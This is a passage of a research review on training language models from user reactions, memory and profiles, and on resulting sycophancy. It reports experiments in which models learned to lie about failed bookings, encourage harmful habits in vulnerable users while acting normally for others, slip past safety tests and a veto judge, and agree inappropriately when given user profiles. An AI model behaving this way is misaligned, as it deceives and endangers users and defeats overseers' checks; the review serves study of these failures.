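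*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why a judgement changed. If someone changed their mind after thinking through all the information, the system should usually follow the new judgement, but if their answers vary at random, it should treat the variation as noise. To apply this to the woman with the café plan, an assistant would need to know whether she had weighed the risk to her father or had simply heard forty times that the plan was brilliant.

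## Experiments that train models on users' reactions

In the example of Bob, a system that maximised his ratings turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Researchers have since trained language models on the ratings of simulated users, and the models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage substance abuse. Others have trained models on real conversations and found modest improvements, but they didn't test for anything like manipulation.

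### Why users' reactions look like good training data

Users often correct chatbots. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, the user tried again and explained or hinted at what was wrong with the last reply. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were like this. Only about 1% expressed praise or satisfaction.

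Paid raters usually judge answers to questions they didn't ask. A user who runs the model's code can report an error that a rater reading the same code may miss. Users' reactions also cost the company nothing and cover whatever people use the product for.

Reactions are hard to learn from because they can mean several things. The woman with the café plan might write back, "You forgot that the rent goes up in year two," or "That was a bit negative." Both messages indicate that the reply fell short, but only the first gives the model a fact about the plan.

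### What models have learned from real conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained a model using users' complaints. When a WildChat user objected to a reply, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote the reply to take the objection into account. Training then made the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The model also received a short profile of each user, which a language model wrote from that user's earlier conversations.

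Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without rewrites. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write its reply if it had known what the user would say next. Suppose a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The model calculates the probability of each token in its old reply twice, with and without the complaint in view. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

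$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, complaint, earlier tokens})}{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, earlier tokens})}$$

The extra words are less likely when the complaint is in the model's context, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training lowers their probability. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the two probabilities would have been nearly equal and the model would have learned almost nothing.

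An earlier study was less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the complaint along with the question for one set of answers and the question alone for the other. They then trained two smaller models on each set.

| Study | Training data | Comparison | Main result |
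|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Conversations with 1,268 WildChat users | The same procedure, with rewrites that ignored the user's objection | An AI judge preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, against 46.3% for the comparison and 32.5% before training |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 14,000 WildChat conversations | The same model before training | Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general chat test and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following checkable instructions |
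| Liu and colleagues | 20,000 WildChat conversations | New answers written without seeing the complaint | Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 against 6.38 on short questions, but 23.4 against 28.0 on longer and harder ones |

The comparison model in the Meta study is close to the third copy described at the start of this report, which gets the extra material without the interaction. It was trained without users' objections and gained 13.8 points, while the full method gained 19.5. So about 70% of the improvement came from further training on the same prompts, and the objections added roughly six points.

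Those six points depended partly on filtering. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove rewrites that it scored below the original replies, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, the total gain was only 2.5 points. In effect, a model of what people generally prefer determined which users' feedback was used. Ten people also compared replies and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 73% of the time, but this doesn't show how much the objections contributed.

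Raw feedback is poor training data partly because much of it is personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The request is reasonable, but a shared model that learned from it would start leaving cheese out of everyone's recipes. When they had a model sort real complaints, it judged that only 48% should change the answer for all users. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results on harder questions. Those questions mostly contained clear instructions, which a model may follow less closely once it has learned to guess at unstated wishes.

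Praise has its own problems. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one of their two datasets, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get a model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied.

All these scores mainly measure whether replies please users or follow their instructions. In the Meta study, the judge read a summary of a user's past conversations and estimated which reply that user would rate higher. Predicting what one person wants is knowledge of values in a narrow sense, but the preferences that the researchers analysed most closely were about expertise, length, tone and structure. A second version of the method, which scored replies against each user's profile, beat a version with generic scores by 8.3 points on personalisation. On a standard chat test that did not involve particular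 users, the two were almost level, at 77.9% and 77.0%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested personalisation with simulated users. When a user liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's over 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This adaptation is impressive, but the method would follow any consistent preference in the same way. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's own hidden reward, but they warn that it can't by itself tell harmless signals from harmful ones.

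### When a correction contains something the model missed

The best evidence that users' reactions carry new information comes from a study that did not train any models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to revise flawed replies, with and without the user's feedback. On real complaints, the larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

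The researchers also planted errors in good replies. In one example, they removed the word "inactive" from a command to delete inactive users' accounts, so it would delete everyone's. The larger model fixed 86% of the planted errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the smaller model's rate rose from 43% to 78%.

AI judges often failed to notice these improvements. In real cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that reply just 34% of the time for the larger model. A further test suggests that judges more often miss an improvement when they couldn't have found the error on their own. When the larger model acted as judge, it picked the corrected reply 88% of the time if it could have fixed the error itself, but only 72% if it had needed feedback. A user's correction is most valuable for the errors that a model can't find on its own.

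The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. The study counted a problem as fixed if the new reply addressed the complaint, which favours replies written with access to the complaint. Human checks agreed only weakly with these judgements on real data (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. But the same model planted the errors and wrote the feedback, so the feedback was based on exact information about what was wrong, which real users often lack.

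### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a simpler signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The current model talks with simulated users, played by other language models.
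2. The simulated users rate the conversations. The best count as thumbs-up and the worst as thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely.
4. The updated model starts again with new conversations, until ratings stop rising.

The researchers wrote 28 sub-environments in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations. In each setting, they gave the users a reason to reward bad behaviour.

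| Setting | Sub-environments | Why users rewarded bad behaviour | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12 | They wanted support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage violence, theft or substance abuse, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with bookings | 4 | They couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had worked, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
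| Advice on a risky action | 8 | Those who took the risk enjoyed it at first and rated later replies more highly | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 4 | They liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the original model almost never behaved this way outside the advice setting, and the training could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the shift towards harmful behaviour. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

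Every user in those experiments was exploitable, which isn't realistic for therapy-style conversations. So the researchers made only a small share of the therapy users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gave the rest sensible reactions. When 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Two users with almost identical stories got opposite replies because their descriptions mentioned different character traits. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer said that the vulnerable users were gullible.

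In one sense, training improved this model's understanding of its users. It learned to identify those who would welcome bad advice, which is a kind of knowledge about their values, and it gave them that advice. When the researchers let a similar model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent.

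### Fixes and tests that failed

Continuing to train the model on examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues tried this with up to 75% of the training data coming from safety datasets.

They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that trained the model against the vetoed replies. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such remarks were harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect than lies about bookings.

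Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests might have concluded that the model had become safer. The test questions didn't resemble messages from vulnerable users, so they probably never triggered the behaviour. Reading conversations from the training environment would have given a developer a better chance of finding it, although AI judges missed some of the subtler manipulation in those conversations.

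### Were the users too easy to exploit?

The main objection is that the researchers built the result into the experiment. They designed users who rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned to behave badly.

Williams and colleagues agree that their simulated reactions don't represent real users in general, and they call the setting about risky actions unrealistic. But they reply that their argument doesn't need most users to be exploitable. Some people do reward validation, many give feedback before they know how things turned out, and nobody sees everything an assistant does. If it is enough for 2% of users to be exploitable, a developer can't rely on the good sense of the rest. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

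The experiment shows how many exploitable users it takes for a model to learn to exploit them, but not how consistent those users have to be. The simulated 2% had recognisable traits and reliably rewarded encouragement. Real vulnerable people differ from one another, often give no feedback, and may resent encouragement that someone very similar would welcome. A model might therefore learn to exploit them much more slowly, or not at all.

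The objection applies less to the booking setting, which doesn't need gullible users. A sensible person who believes she has a ticket might well click thumbs-up. Lying about a booking is less shocking than encouraging drug use, but it is better evidence of what could happen in an ordinary product. A later section covers evidence from real users, which comes mostly from companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Meta's training on reactions in a live product.

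### How a small bias grows

The simulated users had strong biases, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows why even a weak bias can have a large effect if training optimizes strongly enough.

If RLHF finds the best possible balance between a high reward and staying close to the starting model, each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by an exponential factor and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

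$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{b\, r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} P_{\text{old}}(y')\, e^{b\, r(y')}}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $b$ is how strongly training favours reward over staying put.

Suppose the woman says that her café will be full from the first week. The model agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. Users' average approval is 0.60 for agreement and 0.55 for correction, and training uses approval as the reward. At $b = 10$, the new probability of agreement is

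$$\frac{0.20\, e^{6}}{0.20\, e^{6} + 0.80\, e^{5.5}} \approx 0.29$$

| Strength of training ($b$) | Replies that agree | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.560 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.565 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.588 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.599 |

Agreement almost quadruples between the first row and the third, while approval rises by less than 0.03, so a company that tracked only approval would see a slight improvement.

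Shapira and colleagues give the exact condition for this to happen. For a given prompt, training makes agreement more common if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{b\, r(y)} \mid y \text{ agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{b\, r(y)} \mid y \text{ corrects}\right]$$

where both averages are over the starting model's responses. When $b$ is small, this amounts to asking whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. When $b$ is large, the few highest-scoring replies matter most. Suppose corrections always score 0.55, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.50 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 0.70. Agreement now has the lower average, 0.52. At $b = 10$ its share stays at about 20%, but at $b = 50$ it jumps to 98%, nearly all of it the charming kind. So a developer can't rule out the problem by checking that honest replies score better on average.

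In RLHF, the bias comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. If that model can fit people's choices exactly, it will give agreeing replies a higher average reward than correcting ones whenever the log-odds of people preferring the agreeing reply are positive on average. Human preference data does lean towards agreement, by an amount given in the next section.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the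 questions where agreeing replies scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. Optimising for human approval therefore helped on most questions, at least among those with a known answer.

They also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake in it. They haven't tested this, but it is a good reason to expect thumbs-up clicks to be more biased than paid raters' judgements, since a paid rater reading the café plan wouldn't be hoping for the tables to be full.

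As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the café example, a penalty of 0.05 would cancel the advantage exactly and keep agreement at 20%. Applying the penalty requires a way to recognise both that a reply agrees with a belief and that the belief is false. That is manageable for a trivia question but harder for the café plan, because the woman was asking whether it was a mistake.

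### Warmth, accuracy and approval

Training can also make a model less accurate even when it doesn't reward errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), describes how they had 3,667 replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, trained the models on the rewrites, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

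In the preprint, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points on plain questions, below the headline range. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the condition, which suggests that warmth rather than retraining caused the increase. If training on users' reactions favours warm replies, it may also cause some of these errors.

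Whether people do prefer less accurate assistants is a separate question, which sycophancy researchers hardly studied for years. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, have now compared accuracy and approval directly. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, with no further training. One had no special instructions, and the other three were instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic.

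All four versions scored 53–54% on plain knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the default version 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The default and the two sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly on any of these. Training on such ratings would push a model away from the accurate behaviour and do little to stop it from becoming more sycophantic.

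That inference is somewhat uncertain because the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks. Questions about the working week have no agreed answer, so participants had little chance to notice an error. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed with people, so participants may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by training the model to disagree more politely.

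The accurate version didn't produce clearly better results either. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions. In the discussions, people became less confident in their opinion 14% of the time with the accurate version and 4% with the default. Some of them may have learned something useful but not very pleasant, that the question was harder than they had thought.

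### The signal and the interaction

Several of the bad results in these experiments involved very little contact with users, so they do not establish that such contact corrupts a model. The warm models learned from rewritten text, not from users' reactions to what they wrote. The amplification result applies equally to paid raters who never talk to the model. In the therapy-style setting, each conversation was one message, one reply and one rating. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

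The booking setting shows most clearly what went wrong. The model learned to lie because users rated it straight after the conversation, before they could know what had happened. If they had rated it on the day of the trip, after arriving at the airport without a ticket, they would have given the lie a thumbs-down. The users, the conversations and the amount of interaction would all have been the same.

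Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, by contrast, are about what users say. A complaint that names the missing word in a command helps because it contains a fact, and a thumbs-down on the same reply would contain much less information. But a model with fixed weights can also use that fact within the conversation, so the result supports using what users say more than it supports updating weights. Of these experiments, the Meta study comes closest to measuring what training on such comments adds, and it found a gain of about six points in predicted preference, with heavy filtering.

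None of the studies trained a model twice on the same conversations with different signals, such as the user's first reaction and her considered view a year later. None of them tested moral competence before and after training, either. For the café plan, the most useful version of the experiment would also ask for the view of the father, who has never used the app and so has never been able to give feedback through it.

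## Experiments with memory and user profiles

A product can adapt a model to a person by placing text about her before each new question. That text might be her past conversations in full, a few passages that a search program picked out, or a short profile that a language model wrote from them. In symbols, the product replaces

$$P_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}) \quad \text{with} \quad P_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{profile}, \text{question})$$

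where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay the same.

Suppose the woman with the café plan returns a month later, and her profile says that her father has just retired and that she responds well to encouragement. The note about her father could improve the advice, but the note about encouragement could make it worse.

### Predicting one person's preferences

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models infer users' preferences from past conversations. They used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 users, who mostly revealed their tastes in passing, for instance through an email they wanted polished. The tested model then got a new question from the same user and chose among four reasonable answers, only one of which suited that user. OpenAI's models from 2025 chose correctly 37–48% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

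The models did best (48.9%) when a preference fitted a stereotype of people like the user, and much worse (33.0%) when it went against one, so some of their success came from knowing about the group rather than the person. They scored only 17.5% on keeping other people's preferences separate from the user's own, though this figure varied a lot across models and conversation lengths. In the café case, a model making this error would confuse the woman's appetite for risk with her father's.

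Removing irrelevant conversations didn't help significantly, which suggests that the models had more trouble interpreting the clues than finding them. The researchers then trained a small model to keep a running profile of at most 2,048 tokens. It reads the history in chunks $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and rewrites the profile $M$ after each one:

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1})$$

Training rewarded the model when the final profile led to a good answer. The model scored 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for the same small model trained to read the whole history and 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. So a short profile can hold most of what matters, at least for these users. Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because the same procedure produced the training and test questions.

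This is still hard for newer models. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and memory on 200 users built from pooled records of real social-media activity. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the records as an agent, scored 53.7% across a wide range of tasks. Replacing the full history with a written memory raised GPT-5.5's score on personalised replies from 46.6% to 57.7%, but lowered its overall score from 53.4% to 49.4%.

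One task resembles the problem of the father's savings. The system has to decide whether to warn users, without being asked, when their records suggest they are about to make a mistake. For example, a user might ask about trains to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from JFK. No combination scored above 12.5%, even with the relevant fact in memory.

These tests mostly concern tastes and interests. For attitudes and values, the evidence from real people is mixed. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that a rater's past judgements help a model predict their other judgements, and that a short written profile of the rater's values keeps over 70% of the useful information. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models given interviews with people predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with an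 accuracy of 0.83. Models given only demographics reached 0.74. A score of 1 means predicting people's answers as well as they repeat their own.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported less encouraging results. Models given rich data about each person reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, but they were not significantly more accurate than models given only demographics. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) explains why good average results can mislead. If most people score near the middle on a personality trait, a model that predicts the middle for everyone will have a low average error without distinguishing one person from another.

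People's opinion of their profile isn't conclusive evidence of its accuracy either. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people chatted for a month with a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, then compared its chart of their values with a chart from a standard questionnaire. According to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), 13 came away convinced that AI can understand human values, and five preferred the AI's chart to their own answers. The AI's chart may have captured something those five had missed, or it may have been more appealing. The study also found that seeing the AI's chart changed how participants understood themselves.

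### Counting only unwarranted agreement

A profile could also make a model more sycophantic, but this is hard to measure because agreement is often right. If the woman correctly says that her rent goes up in year two, a good assistant agrees. A test that penalised all agreement would wrongly score that assistant below one that contradicted everyone.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. Agreement is warranted when a claim is sound, a preference is genuine or an experience deserves acknowledgement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, score replies in three steps:

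1. Each claim in the user's message gets a label for how well the evidence supports it, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. Other labels record how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do.
2. A language model acting as grader sorts the reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. One type is omission, where the reply leaves out a concern it should have raised.
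3. Fixed rules combine the labels with the type of reply. Praising a false claim counts as inappropriate agreement, while praising a sound one doesn't.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and the grader matched their majority label on 275. In the other 24, the grader marked inappropriate agreement where the majority didn't, so its reported rates are probably somewhat too high.

For the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 of the invented users in *PersonaMem-v2*. For each message, it looked for something in the user's profile that would make disagreement awkward and built a false, harmful or distorted claim around it. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's self-image and work, and the nature of AI. They vary in stakes, the user's openness and the kind of pressure. In one, a student has built a college essay around a doubtful statistic about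 student housing and mental health. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach.

None of the 3,298 messages makes a valid claim, so the test can show that a profile makes a model agree when it shouldn't, but not whether the profile also helps the model agree with valid claims.

### Human raters and AI judges

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first looked for a preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

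| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

So raters prefer agreement only weakly, and often where agreement is right. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. The exception is that Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred the more agreeable reply to invalid moral claims. Training on those votes could teach a model to endorse bad behaviour, while training on Community Alignment's ratings might not. Even a small average gap could be harmful, because optimisation can enlarge a small bias, as the previous section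 explained.

The second experiment used AI judges instead of human raters. The researchers picked 20 values that sounded admirable but seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for each value. It wasn't told to reward flattery, but its instructions for supportiveness favoured replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

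The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on scores from judges that stressed each value or played it down. After 1,000 steps, the copies agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time when the judge stressed the value and 36.93% when it played the value down, a gap of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%. The gap was positive for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. Stressing a value like empathy is therefore risky mainly when the instructions define it as agreeing with people.

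### What a profile does to agreement

The largest effect came from memory. The researchers gave 14 models the same messages with different text in front of them.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The user's own one-paragraph profile | +7.0 |
| A very different user's profile | +0.3 (not significant) |
| A long conversation with the same user | +1.7 |
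| A long conversation with a very different user | +2.2 |
| A long series of maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |

With the user's own profile, the rate rose by 6.97 points, from roughly 22% to 29%. All 14 models became worse, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose by 0.3 points, while GPT-4o mini's rose by 21.4. Newer models were also affected, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 24.3% to 33.6%.

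A stranger's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the user's own did, so some of the rise has nothing to do with knowing the user. Length can't explain the rise, because the technical questions lowered agreement. Perhaps any personal conversation makes a model friendlier and less likely to disagree.

By contrast, the profile had a clear effect only when it belonged to the right person. The models must therefore have used something in it, but not necessarily anything about the person's values. Claude had written each message to exploit a detail in that user's profile, such as professional credentials. A profile that confirms those credentials makes the user more believable, even when the claim is outside their field.

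Two further results suggest that the models weren't simply giving people what they wanted. AI judges rated how strongly each profile suggested that the user wanted agreement. Across all users, the profile raised the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 58%, but each standard deviation increase in that rating added only about 7% to the effect. So users described as happy to be proved wrong probably got more unwarranted agreement too. The profile also raised inappropriate agreement by 11.6 points on claims about the nature of AI, compared with 5.2 on factual claims, although a user's life story is not evidence of whether a chatbot has feelings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat both patterns as descriptive, because they didn't design the experiment to test them.

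The researchers also say their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because real people's records are patchier than these profiles and most questions aren't designed to exploit them.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges bring their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students averaged 90 messages each. The researchers then tested five models with each student's conversations in the context window, with a memory profile drawn from those conversations, or with neither.

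The test questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose ten questions where the forum had decided the person was in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student might plausibly have asked them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations, in points | Change with a memory profile, in points |
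|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. Models that understood a student better didn't agree with that student more.

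The results were different for political explanations. The same two models explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But better knowledge of a student's values did lead to more mirroring of them. When a model had described a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it couldn't infer them.

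Both studies found that a short profile usually increases agreement more than the raw conversations do, but they differ greatly on the size of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rate rose by 45 points in the student study and by only two or three in the Meta study. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply. They suspect that such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. If so, developers could remove much of the problem by rewording the instruction. OpenAI has also acknowledged that memory can worsen sycophancy, which the next section discusses.

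The studies also found different effects from irrelevant text. In the student study, conversations with no information about the student raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Meta study, technical questions lowered it slightly. The student study used factual questions and writing tasks as filler, so the kind of filler may matter. The choice of models may also matter.

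### When adapting to someone is flattery

Neither study shows how much a model *should* adapt to someone's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their grader doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. Jain and colleagues do use moral disagreements, but they treat a Reddit forum's verdict on who was wrong as the correct answer.

A useful check is to ask the same question with two profiles that differ only in what the user would like to hear. If the woman asks what music to play while she bakes before opening, and her profile says she loves jazz, the model should suggest jazz. If her profile mentions heavy metal instead, the answer should change, because a good answer to this question depends mostly on what she likes.

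Suppose a user who is planning a café predicts that every table will be full from the first week. Whether she is right is a question of fact. Knowing that she has dreamed of this café since childhood can reasonably change how the model tells her the forecast is doubtful, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true. Other facts in her profile may count as evidence, such as having already opened two cafés that filled up at once. A memory system can introduce an error by storing "the café will be full" instead of "she expects the café to be full". *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) proposes a test for this mistake, which scores whether a user's claim later returns from memory as an unattributed fact.

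Using her father's savings is a harder case. Suppose the profile shows that she sees family money as shared and thinks parents should back their children's ventures. Many people agree with her, and a model that lectured her about financial independence would be pushing a different set of values. The model should respect her view by reasoning from it. But even on that view, her father is part of the family, so it matters whether he has agreed and what he will live on if the café fails. Leaving out those questions because she doesn't welcome them would be sycophantic. If she says that he doesn't need to know, the model should object, because her belief that family money is shared doesn't let her consent for him.

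A worked example from the Meta study separates empathy from sycophancy in a similar way. A tenant's daughter has become ill after the landlord ignored mould for six months, and the tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. The good reply accepts that the anger is justified, objects to the fake reviews and suggests one honest, documented review. *FIGS* (2026) offers a more general rule. A reply is sycophantic if it gives the user more credit, or someone else more blame, than the conversation independently supports. If a user is talking about her father, "It makes sense that you want your father involved" would pass, but "Your father will be proud to help" wouldn't, because only she has spoken.

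Even an accurate profile may describe only part of a user. *Value Faces* (2026) found that the values people show in conversation differ from one relationship to another. If most of a woman's chats are about suppliers and rent, her profile will describe a determined business owner and may contain very little about what she thinks she owes her father.

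## Evidence from products that learn from their users

Training a model's weights on users' reactions changes the replies everyone gets, whereas a profile changes them for one person. It also lets a company use millions of real reactions instead of simulated ones. Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have each described doing this with a live product. By each company's own measures, users responded better to the trained model. Each company also got unwanted behaviour, including flattery and needless goodbyes.

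The three newer systems went wrong without users trying to make them misbehave. The best-known early failures were cruder. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and took it down within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, so it isn't clear how much Tay had learned. Meta's BlenderBot 3, which Americans could try from August 2022, also made offensive remarks within days. But its weights were fixed while people used it, so their feedback hadn't trained it to make those remarks. Meta later trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations and comments, with methods for discounting people who were trying to mislead it.

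### Cursor's live training

Cursor makes an editor for programmers. It first tried live training on Tab, a small model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

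$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version and collected fresh user reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours.

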